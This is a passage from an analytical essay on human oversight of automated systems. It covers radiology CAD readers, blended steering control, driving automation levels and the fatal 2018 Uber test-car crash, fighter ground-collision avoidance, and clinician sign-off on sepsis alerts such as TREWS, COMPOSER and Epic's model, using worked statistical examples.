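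The experienced radiologists gained significantly from the second reader but not from the concurrent one. This is weaker evidence of a difference than it sounds, because the two confidence intervals overlap heavily (1.2 to 10.5 and −1.9 to 8.3) and Boone and colleagues don't report a test of the difference. They also mention a study of seven moderately experienced radiologists in which both arrangements helped, especially the concurrent one.

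With concurrent marks, inexperienced radiologists' reading time fell from 11.2 minutes per case to 8.9, while experienced radiologists' rose from 7.9 to 8.7. Boone and colleagues suggest that the inexperienced readers paid less attention to unmarked stretches of bowel and that the experienced readers were warier of the software. The inexperienced readers still found many more patients with polyps, so the marks helped them more than any loss of attention hurt. Boone and colleagues expect that a second reader would help this group even more, but they had no data to check this.

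People can serve as concurrent readers too. In *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers* (Nair, Screaton and colleagues, 2017), radiographers, who operate the scanners, marked nodules for four radiologists in a UK lung screening trial. The radiologists' average sensitivity rose from 77.5% to 90.8%, their false alarms rose from 0.33 to 0.60 per scan, and their reading time fell from 9.1 to 7.2 minutes, not counting the radiographers' own time. These effects may therefore come from having candidates marked in advance, whoever marks them.

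The mix of cases probably also affects how much time AI saves. Gleeson and colleagues cite data from breast screening in which AI shortened the reading of normal images and slightly lengthened the reading of abnormal ones. A screening programme in which most images are normal can therefore save more time than a clinic that follows patients with known cancer. For accuracy, the colonography data slightly favour a second reader, at least among experienced radiologists.

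### Steering together

A radiologist can ignore a mark, and only her own conclusions go into the report. In blended control, both parties act at once and a computer combines their commands:

$$\text{command} = (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{human} + \alpha \cdot \text{system}$$

The weight α runs from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the system does. Suppose a driver drifts 40 cm left of the middle of her lane while the system steers toward the middle. With α at 0.5, the car travels 20 cm left of the middle, and any other weight also keeps it in the lane.

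Now suppose a fallen crate 2 metres wide lies directly ahead of a car 1.8 metres wide. To miss it, the middle of the car must pass more than 1.9 metres to one side of the middle of the crate. The driver swerves 2.5 metres left and the system swerves 2.5 metres right. Either swerve alone would be safe. Counting left as negative, an equal blend gives

$$0.5 \times (-2.5) + 0.5 \times 2.5 = 0$$

and the car hits the crate head-on. A weight of 0.25 doesn't save it, because the car then moves only 1.25 metres left. The blend is safe only if α is below 0.12 or above 0.88, which means that one of the two is more or less driving alone.

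Averaging two safe commands is reliably safe only if every command between them is also safe. This holds for small corrections within a lane, but not for a choice between going left or right around an obstacle. A designer can avoid the problem by having the system settle on a side before blending. If the driver starts to swerve left, the system should drop its own plan, find the best path to the left and blend the driver's command with that.

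Many experimental cars combine the driver's and the system's commands in the steering wheel. A motor gently turns the wheel, so the driver can feel what the system is doing and push against it. Mulder, Abbink and Boer (2012), in *Sharing Control With Haptics*, tested this with 42 drivers on curves in a simulator. When drivers shared the wheel, their largest deviation from the ideal line was 11% smaller than when they steered alone, and they reversed the wheel 16% less often. The system steering alone cut the largest deviation by 35%. As in most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, the pair did better than the person alone but not better than the stronger of the two alone. Mulder and colleagues still favour sharing, because it keeps the driver involved in case the system fails.

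If both parties are aiming for the same path, the best weight depends on how accurate each of them is. Suppose their errors are unrelated and average out to zero, with typical sizes (standard deviations) of σ_h for the human and σ_s for the system. The blend's typical error is smallest when

$$\alpha = \frac{\sigma_h^2}{\sigma_h^2 + \sigma_s^2}$$

If the driver's typical error is 30 cm and the system's is 10 cm, α should be 0.9. The blend's typical error is then about 9.5 cm, barely better than the system alone. Blending helps more when the two are equally good. If each has a typical error of 20 cm, an equal blend reduces it to about 14 cm.

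But a fixed weight is risky. Suppose low sun blinds the camera and the system's typical error grows to 60 cm. The best weight falls to 0.2, which gives a typical error of 27 cm. If α stays at 0.9, the typical error is 54 cm, much worse than the driver would manage alone. The weight should therefore fall as the system's uncertainty grows, which works only if the system can detect that its camera has become unreliable.

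The system may also misjudge what the person is trying to do. *A Policy-Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) examined people steering a robot arm by remote control while software guessed which object they were reaching for and helped them reach it. The user study indicated that the weight given to the software's input should depend on the robot's confidence in its guess and on the individual user. Strong assistance helps when the guess is right, but when it is wrong the person has to work against the robot to reach a different object.

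Blending also complicates any argument about the driver's legal responsibility after an accident, because the car was following a command that neither the driver nor the system gave.

### Watching a car drive itself

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns or helps briefly, as in emergency braking | Drives |
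| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road constantly and corrects the system |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions, without needing a person to take over | Nothing while those conditions last |
| 5 | Does all the driving everywhere | Nothing |

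The person's job changes most between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 she has to notice the danger herself, while at Level 3 she can wait for a request. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a crash involving a test car that was meant to become a Level 4 vehicle. But while the software was unfinished, the car's operator had to watch the road just as a Level 2 driver does.

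In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this job is difficult. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks they couldn't automate, including watching for the automation's failures. An operator also needs more skill than usual when something goes wrong, but the automation has taken away her practice. If the computer uses more information than she can follow, she can't check its decisions step by step and has to judge whether the result looks acceptable.

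People are also bad at watching for rare events. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in equal steps and occasionally made a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. A good driving system produces far fewer events that need a response than this dull, artificial task did, although a road gives a driver more to look at. If a car needs correcting once in 3,000 miles and averages 30 miles an hour, the driver watches for 100 hours between corrections.

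The NTSB calls the result automation complacency, meaning that an operator monitors a system less well than she should. It cites research showing that people detect failures less often when failures are rare. This is similar to the problem described earlier, that a more accurate system is harder for a person to improve. The risk is greatest when a car makes mistakes too rarely to keep its driver alert but still needs her to catch them.

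A takeover, in which the operator resumes control from a system that is already acting, also needs time. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds, in which a car at 70 miles an hour covers roughly 85 metres. Drivers took longer when they were holding a device such as a phone, doing a task that needed their eyes, or going through their first takeover in the experiment. They were also slower when the request came without a sound or vibration, or when the situation was less urgent.

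Takeover times vary much more when there is no emergency. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when they felt ready, and they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A designer who allows only for the average would leave many drivers too little time. These times are measured from the system's takeover request, which a Level 2 system may never issue because it often makes its worst mistakes without detecting a problem.

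In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using the company's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" software had run red lights or entered the wrong lane. The software is a Level 2 system, so drivers must supervise it at all times. The agency asked, among other things, whether drivers had enough warning or time to step in, which is the right question to ask of any system that relies on supervision. Opening an investigation doesn't establish a defect.

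### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software had been driving the car, a Volvo, for 19 minutes, with one operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
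|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian by radar and classes her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclasses her as an unknown object and predicts that it will stay still | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown", and between predicting no movement and movement along the next lane | Still looking down |
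| 2.6 | Reclasses her as a bicycle, at first stationary, then travelling along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Reclasses her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Reclasses her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, can no longer steer round her and begins a one-second pause before any emergency braking | Still looking down |
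| About 1 | Continues the pause | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Ends the pause, sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer left |
| 0 | | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software detected the pedestrian in plenty of time but did not predict where she was going. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it had no record of her walking steadily across the road. It also made no allowance for pedestrians intending to cross away from a crosswalk, although it could sometimes predict such a crossing if it had tracked and classified the person correctly throughout.

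Uber had added the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the pause, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the software did not alert her. When the pause ended, the software was allowed to brake hard only if this would prevent the collision altogether, not if it would merely make the collision less severe.

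By a rough calculation, removing the pause alone would probably not have prevented the collision. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was doing 43 mph and had about 73 feet left. Police tests found that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g, which would have stopped it in about 68 feet if the brakes had acted instantly. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, and within that limit the car would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph, even without the pause.

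The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, including 23 glances in roughly the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at that time. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the pedestrian and begin to respond.

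The lower figure seems cautious. When the car came out of a bend, 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 243 feet away and needed about 70 feet to stop. At its speed, a driver could have waited around 2.6 seconds before braking fully and still stopped in time. That is close to the average takeover time in experiments, and someone already watching the road should be faster.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the software had sounded an alert because it was disengaging, and the same operator took over three seconds later, which showed that she could respond to a request. In the crash, the alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any human to respond. The design depended on her noticing the danger without a prompt, which she had stopped doing.

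Uber had made several decisions that left little protection against such a lapse. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two sets of radar could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two computers' commands. Volvo later ran 20 simulated versions of the pedestrian's walk with its own system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo rated the pedestrian function only up to 43 mph, about the speed the car had been travelling. But a British research centre repeated the scenario on a track with a dummy, and the standard car again either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

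Around five months before the crash, Uber had also gone from two people in each car to one. The second person had recorded unusual events on a laptop, and Uber reasoned that a simpler tablet let the operator do both jobs. The change gave the operator a reason to look away from the road and left her without a colleague who could also watch it and would have noticed the television show.

Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the footage, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked hers. From the footage it reviewed between April 2017 and February 2018, the company identified 18 operators who had broken its rule against phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. Uber therefore knew that some operators looked at their phones, and its training prepared operators for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks.

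The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. As contributing factors it listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The operator's distraction was deliberate, so calling it only a natural decline in vigilance would be too generous. But a company that tests cars for thousands of hours should expect some operators to look away at the wrong moment, and Uber had removed most of the safeguards that could have compensated.

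Uber later kept Volvo's braking system on during tests, put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. Uber also removed the pause and made the software keep an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it. In Uber's simulation, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

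### When the system intervenes last

In Tempe, the computer drove and the person was supposed to step in at the last moment. Some fighter aircraft reverse these roles, with the pilot flying and the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) stepping in only when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

The system compares the aircraft's position and path with a terrain map. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, it prompts the pilot when it calculates that impact is imminent, takes over if the pilot doesn't respond, and returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path. Defence Blog reports that the system needs no action from the pilot, who may be distracted or unconscious, but that the pilot can override it.

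Auto GCAS is meant to stop pilots from flying working aircraft into the ground, which Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, reports accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of deaths among F-16 pilots. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* reports that testers recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure before the US Air Force installed the system. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014.

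That count comes from an organisation that helped to develop the system, and it includes only successes. The laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes is also its own estimate. Still, a saved aircraft is better evidence than most claims about accidents avoided, because if a jet is seconds from the ground and the pilot hasn't reacted, it is fairly clear that it would have crashed.

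Both Uber and the designers of Auto GCAS had to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. Uber's software held back and relied on a person to act, while Auto GCAS waits until very late and then acts by itself. Waiting makes its prediction more reliable, because a pilot who was flying low on purpose would normally have pulled up by then. Under the earlier rule for acting or asking, the system should then act, because intervention is likely to be right and there is no time to ask. An unnecessary pull-up is also usually much less harmful than a crash.

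The division of work also suits each party better. The pilot has the active job, which keeps his attention on the flight and his skills in use, while the computer monitors for a rare event without getting bored. Volvo's emergency braking divides the work the same way when a person drives the car. This is harder to do well on a road because pedestrians, unlike mapped terrain, can stop or turn back, and the software can misclassify them as bicycles.

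Many other predictive systems can't delay their alerts until the last moment. For example, staff need to treat sepsis early, before they are sure the patient has it, so a model that alerted them only once the diagnosis was obvious would be of little use.

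## Human sign-off on alerts

A model that warns staff before they can be sure of a diagnosis will raise many false alarms, so hospitals usually ask a nurse or doctor to check each alert before anyone treats the patient. This check can stop a false alarm from leading to treatment, but it doesn't affect which patients the software flags.

### From score to record

An alert goes through seven steps and can fail at any of them.

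| Step | What happens with a sepsis alert | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The model turns the patient's record into a risk score | The record lacks a recent blood test |
| Threshold | The software compares the score with a limit the hospital has set | An ill patient scores below the limit |
| Delivery | A message appears on somebody's screen | Nobody opens that screen for an hour |
| Review | A nurse looks at the patient and the record | She has no time and looks only at the score |
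| Confirmation | She accepts or rejects the alert | She rejects a correct one |
| Action | A doctor orders tests and antibiotics | The nurse's message doesn't reach the doctor |
| Record | The software stores her answer and the time | It stores the click but not the reason |

How an alert reaches staff is easy to overlook. In the two San Diego emergency departments that use COMPOSER, Boussina and colleagues sent the alerts to nurses because nurses open patients' charts often. An emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients at once and won't see an alert that appears only in a chart they haven't opened.

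The nurse then picks a response. In over half of cases, nurses answered that they would notify a doctor immediately, and in about 6% they closed the alert without answering. They could also answer that they suspected no infection, which means the alert was wrong, or that treatment was already in progress, which means it was late. Neither answer leads to further action, but anyone trying to improve the model needs to know which one the nurse gave, so recording both as "dismissed" would be much less useful.

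The software also has to use what clinicians record. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at a hospital that had replaced a rule-based sepsis alert with TREWS, a machine-learning system developed at Johns Hopkins. One physician complained that the old alert kept prompting for another blood test whenever the physician opened the chart, even after the physician had recorded that the patient didn't have sepsis.

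### What a reviewer can change

Suppose a model screens 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have sepsis. Its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity 90%, so it flags 16 of the 20 and 98 of the other 980. Reviewers then confirm 90% of the correct alerts and 20% of the false ones.

| | Patients with sepsis | Patients without sepsis | Share with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Flagged by the model | 16 | 98 | 14% |
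| Confirmed by a reviewer | 14.4 | 19.6 | 42% |

The reviewers reduce 114 alerts to 34 that lead to action, and triple the share that are correct. They also reject one or two patients who do have sepsis. The sensitivity of the whole arrangement is the model's sensitivity multiplied by the share of correct alerts that reviewers confirm:

$$0.80 \times 0.90 = 0.72$$

The second number can't exceed 1, so the result can't exceed 80%. Better review could recover the 1.6 patients whom reviewers wrongly reject, but not the four who never triggered an alert. If a doctor assumes those four are well because no alert appeared, she may notice them later than she would have without the software.

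Sign-off helps only if reviewers can tell correct alerts from false ones. Here they are 4.5 times as likely to confirm a correct alert as a false one, which lowers the number of false alerts per correct one from about six to about 1.4. If they confirmed 90% of both kinds, they would remove a tenth of the alerts but leave that ratio unchanged.

The sepsis alert system TREWS screened 469,419 patient visits at five hospitals over two years and raised 31,591 alerts. Henry and colleagues report that clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. The hospitals' records also show which patients, in retrospect, met the criteria for sepsis.

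| | Worked example | TREWS |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Sensitivity of the model | 80% | 82% |
| Alerts that were correct | 14% | 25% |
| Correct alerts confirmed, of those evaluated | 90% | 71% |
| False alerts confirmed, of those evaluated | 20% | About 25% |
| Confirmed alerts that were correct | 42% | 51% |
| Patients with sepsis who had a confirmed alert | 72% | 55% |

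The TREWS model identified 82% of patients with sepsis, but clinicians confirmed an alert for only 55%. Most of the gap came from alerts clinicians evaluated and dismissed, and a smaller part from alerts they never evaluated. Some of the dismissals were probably right at the time, because clinicians were judging whether the patient had sepsis at that moment, and a patient can develop it later the same day. Doctors can also treat a patient without filling in the TREWS form, so the share who received treatment was probably higher than 55%.

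Clinicians were more likely to dismiss a correct alert if the patient lacked the usual signs of sepsis. Doctors are also most likely to miss sepsis in these patients without help. At the hospital where Henry and colleagues did their interviews, TREWS sent an alert only after a patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction, because clinicians wanted something they could check at the bedside. The designers gave up some warning time to make alerts easier to confirm.

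### Where to set the threshold

A lower threshold finds more patients with sepsis and raises more false alarms. The table applies three thresholds to the same 1,000 patients, with the same reviewers. (It assumes that the scores of patients with and without sepsis follow bell curves of equal width.)

| Threshold | Sensitivity / specificity of the model | Alerts | Correct | Confirmed | Correct | Overall sensitivity |
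|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% / 68% | 333 | 6% | 80 | 21% | 86% |
| Middle | 80% / 90% | 114 | 14% | 34 | 42% | 72% |
| High | 60% / 97% | 41 | 29% | 17 | 65% | 54% |

When the threshold drops from middle to low, reviewers confirm alerts for 2.7 more patients with sepsis and 43 more without it, or about 16 needless work-ups for each extra sepsis patient found. The change also adds 219 alerts. If each review takes five minutes, staff spend nearly 28 hours on reviews instead of nine and a half.

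The table assumes that reviewers answer every alert at all three thresholds, which is unlikely. If the extra work at the low threshold led them to answer fewer than 84% of alerts, they would confirm fewer patients with sepsis than at the middle threshold, even though the model would flag more of them.

A hospital can't simply copy another hospital's threshold either. Epic Systems, whose record software many US hospitals use, offers a sepsis model that scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model's second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. To find 60% of patients with sepsis, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. Each system had tuned the model to its own patients,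 so the same score meant something different in each place.

### The Epic model

The first version of Epic's sepsis model became a standard example of the risk of installing alerts without testing them. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation, a test run by people other than the developer on their own patients. The model did much worse than Epic had reported. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later test in two Texas emergency departments, reports that in the earlier test, on admitted patients, the model flagged 33% of those who had sepsis, and 12% of those it flagged had sepsis.

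For every 100 patients with sepsis, a model with those figures raises about 275 alerts, of which 33 are correct. A perfect reviewer would remove all 242 false alarms, but 67 of the 100 patients would still have no alert.

Some of the correct alerts may also have come too late to be useful. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the model's success in identifying high-risk patients fell from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. These figures appear to measure how often the model scores a patient with sepsis higher than one without, in which case 53% is close to chance. The model seems to have learned partly from what doctors did once they were worried, so a nurse could correctly confirm an alert when the doctor already suspects sepsis.

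The second version is better. With both versions set to find 60% of patients with sepsis, between 13% and 26% of the second version's alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% of the first version's. Wong and colleagues also found that correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the health system, before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis during that time from the 60% sensitivity figure. These patients made up between 10% and 30% of all sepsis cases, and counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity to between 42% and 54%. Many of them may have been so obviously ill on arrival that nobody needed an alert, but a hospital should not assume that the software covers them.

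The number of false alarms also depends on how researchers count. In a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the new model silently in three Boston-area hospitals, without local tuning. Counting each hospital stay once, they found a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%, and 14.5% of alerts were correct, much as in the worked example, or about six false alerts for each correct one. When they instead assessed the predictions hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, only 4% of alerts were correct, or 24 false alerts for each correct one. The second count is closer to what a nurse sees, because software that rescores a patient every 15 minutes can raise many alerts for the same patient.

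### When people stop answering

Alert fatigue is the decline in attention among people who receive many alerts, most of them false or unimportant. If a nurse receives 24 false sepsis alerts for each correct one and spends five minutes reviewing each alert, she needs about two hours to find one patient with sepsis. She has other patients, so it may be reasonable for her to leave some alerts unanswered.

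Response rates to alerts vary widely. Henry and colleagues write that most systems report responses to only 6% to 45% of alerts, or need dedicated staff to handle them. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged 13% of their Epic sepsis alerts in 2023, and attributes this to workload as well as to the model. Response rates were much higher for TREWS, at 89%, and for COMPOSER, at about 94%. COMPOSER raised only 1.65 alerts per nurse per month.

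Leaving an alert unanswered is different from overriding it. Clinicians overrode 62% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated. Most of those alerts were false, so a high override rate can mean that reviewers are doing their job. The worry is that they also overrode 29% of the correct alerts.

Missing answers do far more damage. The table applies several of the measured response rates to the worked example, assuming reviewers are equally likely to answer correct and false alerts.

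| Alerts answered | Patients with sepsis confirmed, of 20 | Overall sensitivity | Confirmed alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14.4 | 72% | 42% |
| 89% | 12.8 | 64% | 42% |
| 45% | 6.5 | 32% | 42% |
| 13% | 1.9 | 9% | 42% |

The last column stays at 42% whether staff answer every alert or one in eight, so a hospital that checked only whether confirmed alerts were correct would not notice the difference. To measure how many patients with sepsis were missed, it would also have to count those whose alerts nobody answered and those who had no alert.

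Comparing hospitals can't prove that false alarms cause people to stop answering alerts, because the hospitals differ in many other ways. The TREWS records offer somewhat better evidence, since they show that clinicians were less likely to evaluate an alert promptly after a day with many alerts. Clinicians who had recently evaluated an alert were more likely to evaluate the next one. Practice may have made them quicker, or they may have been the ones who liked the system.

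When false alarms are rare, the opposite risk is automation bias, where people trust a system's output too readily. This bias is one reason the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people don't review AI output consistently.

Hospitals often try to reduce fatigue by muting alerts. Wong and colleagues recommend this, and modelled a rule that silences further alerts on a patient for eight hours after the first. Tuttle and colleagues tested a similar rule and found that it left the model barely better than chance at separating predictions that preceded sepsis from those that didn't. The model's score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

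Suppose a man's score crosses the threshold an hour after he arrives. The nurse examines him, finds nothing wrong and dismisses the alert. The software then sends no more alerts about him until the ninth hour, even if he gets worse in the fifth. People who later develop sepsis often have false alerts early on, so muting tends to block alerts for the patients who need a second one. A hospital could instead allow a new alert if the score rises sharply or a new test result comes back abnormal. This would produce more alerts than full muting, but each would give the nurse a reason to look again.

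### Do prompt answers save lives?

The best-known evidence that sign-off helps patients comes from the TREWS sepsis alert system. Adams and colleagues (2022) followed 590,736 patients in five hospitals and analysed the 6,877 with sepsis whom the system had flagged before anyone started antibiotics. They compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with the rest. After statistical adjustment, patients with prompt confirmation had in-hospital mortality 3.3 percentage points lower, a relative difference of 18.7% (95% confidence interval 9.4% to 27.0%). They also had less organ failure and shorter stays.

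Nobody assigned patients to prompt or slow confirmation of alerts in the study that *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls a trial. Clinicians decided which alerts to confirm and when, and the reasons for their choices may also have affected which patients died. In *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) rate the study at serious risk of bias for this reason.

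Patients whose alerts were promptly confirmed may have differed from the others. A doctor might quickly confirm an alert on a man with a fever and an infected wound, who would probably have received antibiotics soon anyway. She might hesitate over a woman with heart failure and kidney disease, whose symptoms have several possible explanations and who is more likely to die whatever the doctor does. To see how much this could matter, suppose that confirming an alert has no effect. Of 1,000 patients with sepsis, 600 are clear-cut cases, of whom 10% die, and 400 are complicated cases, of whom 22% die. Clinicians promptly confirm alerts for 75% of the clear-cut cases and 50% of the complicated ones.

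| | Clear-cut | Complicated | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed within three hours | 450 | 200 | 45 + 44 = 89 | 13.7% |
| Not confirmed within three hours | 150 | 200 | 15 + 44 = 59 | 16.9% |

Mortality is 19% lower among the patients with prompt confirmation, almost the same as the published figure, even though confirming the alerts saved nobody. Adams and colleagues adjusted for the measured differences between patients, so a hidden difference would need to be about this strong after adjustment to explain the whole result. A weaker one could explain part of it. In the TREWS records, clinicians dismissed correct alerts more often when patients were severely ill in other ways. They also dismissed them more often for younger patients, who are less likely to die, so the two patterns bias the result in opposite directions.

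Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* raises the possibility that patients who waited more than three hours also had a smaller or overwhelmed care team, which could have harmed them with or without an alert. Roy Adams replied that the researchers had controlled for as many factors as they could, and that factors of this kind had little effect on how clinicians responded. They did have some effect, since clinicians dismissed more correct alerts in the evening and at night. Hospital records also rarely capture how stretched a ward is at a given moment.

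Some of the benefit is probably real, since earlier antibiotics improve survival in sepsis and patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly got them sooner. But the study compares patients within hospitals that all used TREWS, so even a perfect version of it couldn't show how many would have died if the hospitals had never installed the system.

Escobar and colleagues (2020) came closer to answering that question with a different alert. Their model scored patients in 19 hospitals every hour for signs that they were getting worse. Nurses working remotely reviewed the scores and called the hospital's rapid response team when they were concerned. The hospitals started the programme at different times, so the researchers could compare flagged patients where it was running with those where it hadn't begun. Mortality within 30 days was 16% lower with the programme (95% confidence interval 10%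 to 22%). Here a patient's group depended on the hospital and the date, not on how a clinician reacted to the alert. Hospitals that started early may still have been better organised, and Taj and colleagues rate the study's risk of bias as moderate.

### COMPOSER and the randomised trials

Boussina and colleagues compared patients with sepsis before and after COMPOSER's introduction, using 705 days of data from before and 145 days from after (December 2022 to April 2023). They report that mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), a relative fall of 17%, which they estimate saved 22 lives.

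The reported fall in mortality is measured against a prediction. Mortality was 10.3% before the change and 9.5% afterwards, a difference of 0.8 points, but the researchers' statistical model predicted that it would otherwise have risen to 11.4%. More than half of the reported benefit therefore comes from the predicted rise. A rise is plausible, because the model allowed for seasonal effects and the period after the change was mostly winter. But the result depends heavily on that prediction, and both departments started using COMPOSER, so there was no department without it for comparison. Only one of the two hospitals had a significant fall.

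The alert may also have changed who counted as having sepsis. The departments recorded about 7.2 patients with sepsis per day before the change and 7.9 after it. Definitions of sepsis often depend on whether staff ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts more of these orders can add mild cases. If the extra patients had all had mild sepsis and survived, mortality would have fallen from 10.3% to 9.3% without the alert saving anyone. Patients' organ-failure scores and lactate levels were about the same in both periods, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

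Boussina and colleagues also found that patients got antibiotics much sooner when the nurse answered that she would notify a doctor. They think the alert may have saved lives this way. But patients got antibiotics almost as early when the nurse answered that treatment was already in progress. Nurses probably gave each of these answers for patients who looked ill, and such patients get antibiotics quickly anyway.

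Nurses passed on about 55% of COMPOSER's alerts to doctors. About 20% of all the alerts were correct (the positive predictive value), so even if nurses passed on every correct one, no more than 37% of the messages that reached doctors could have been correct. That is close to the 42% in the worked example. COMPOSER kept the number of alerts manageable, at about 235 a month across both departments.

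*Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) combined 36 studies of sepsis alerts. A relative risk below 1 means fewer deaths with the alert.

| Studies | Relative risk of death | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 randomised trials | 0.85 | 0.61 to 1.17 |
| 30 non-randomised studies | 0.69 | 0.59 to 0.80 |
| Both combined | 0.71 | 0.62 to 0.81 |

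The combined figure adds little to the second row. Zhang and colleagues used the non-randomised studies as their starting estimate and updated it with the trials. This method weights each source by its precision and, judging from the published intervals, the trials contributed only about 18% of the weight. If the non-randomised studies share a bias, the combined figure has most of it too. The trials alone are compatible with anything from 39% fewer deaths to 17% more.

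Only four of the 36 studies tested machine learning. The relative risk was lower in those studies (0.56) than in the studies of rule-based alerts (0.73), but only one of the four was a randomised trial, with 142 patients in intensive care. The split between the two groups is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues classed a trial by Tarabichi and colleagues as rule-based, although it used Epic's sepsis score, which Taj and colleagues count as machine learning.

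That trial is one of two randomised sepsis trials in Taj and colleagues' review, which covers AI systems in general medicine and emergency care up to May 2026. It included 598 emergency patients with sepsis. When the score was high, the software showed the doctor a flag and messaged a pharmacist. The typical wait for antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, against 22.5 with standard care. The model has a poor record elsewhere, but it seems to have helped when a pharmacist also received the alert. The trial can't separate the effect of the score from that of the pharmacist.

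Kijpaisalratana and colleagues (2024) ran the newer trial with 574 patients in an emergency department in Thailand. They compared a machine-learning alert on a shared staff display with a conventional rule-based alert. With the machine-learning alert, 68.4% of patients got antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% with the rule-based alert, but the typical wait was only slightly shorter, at 46 minutes rather than 50. Both trials analysed only patients who had sepsis, so neither could measure how many people without it received antibiotics they didn't need.

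Outside sepsis, one large randomised trial found that alerts to doctors reduced deaths. Lin and colleagues (2024) warned doctors in Taiwan when a model's analysis of a heart tracing indicated that a patient was at high risk of dying. Among nearly 16,000 patients, 3.6% died within 90 days with the warnings and 4.3% without them. For sepsis, the randomised evidence in these two reviews is stronger that alerts speed up treatment than that they reduce deaths.

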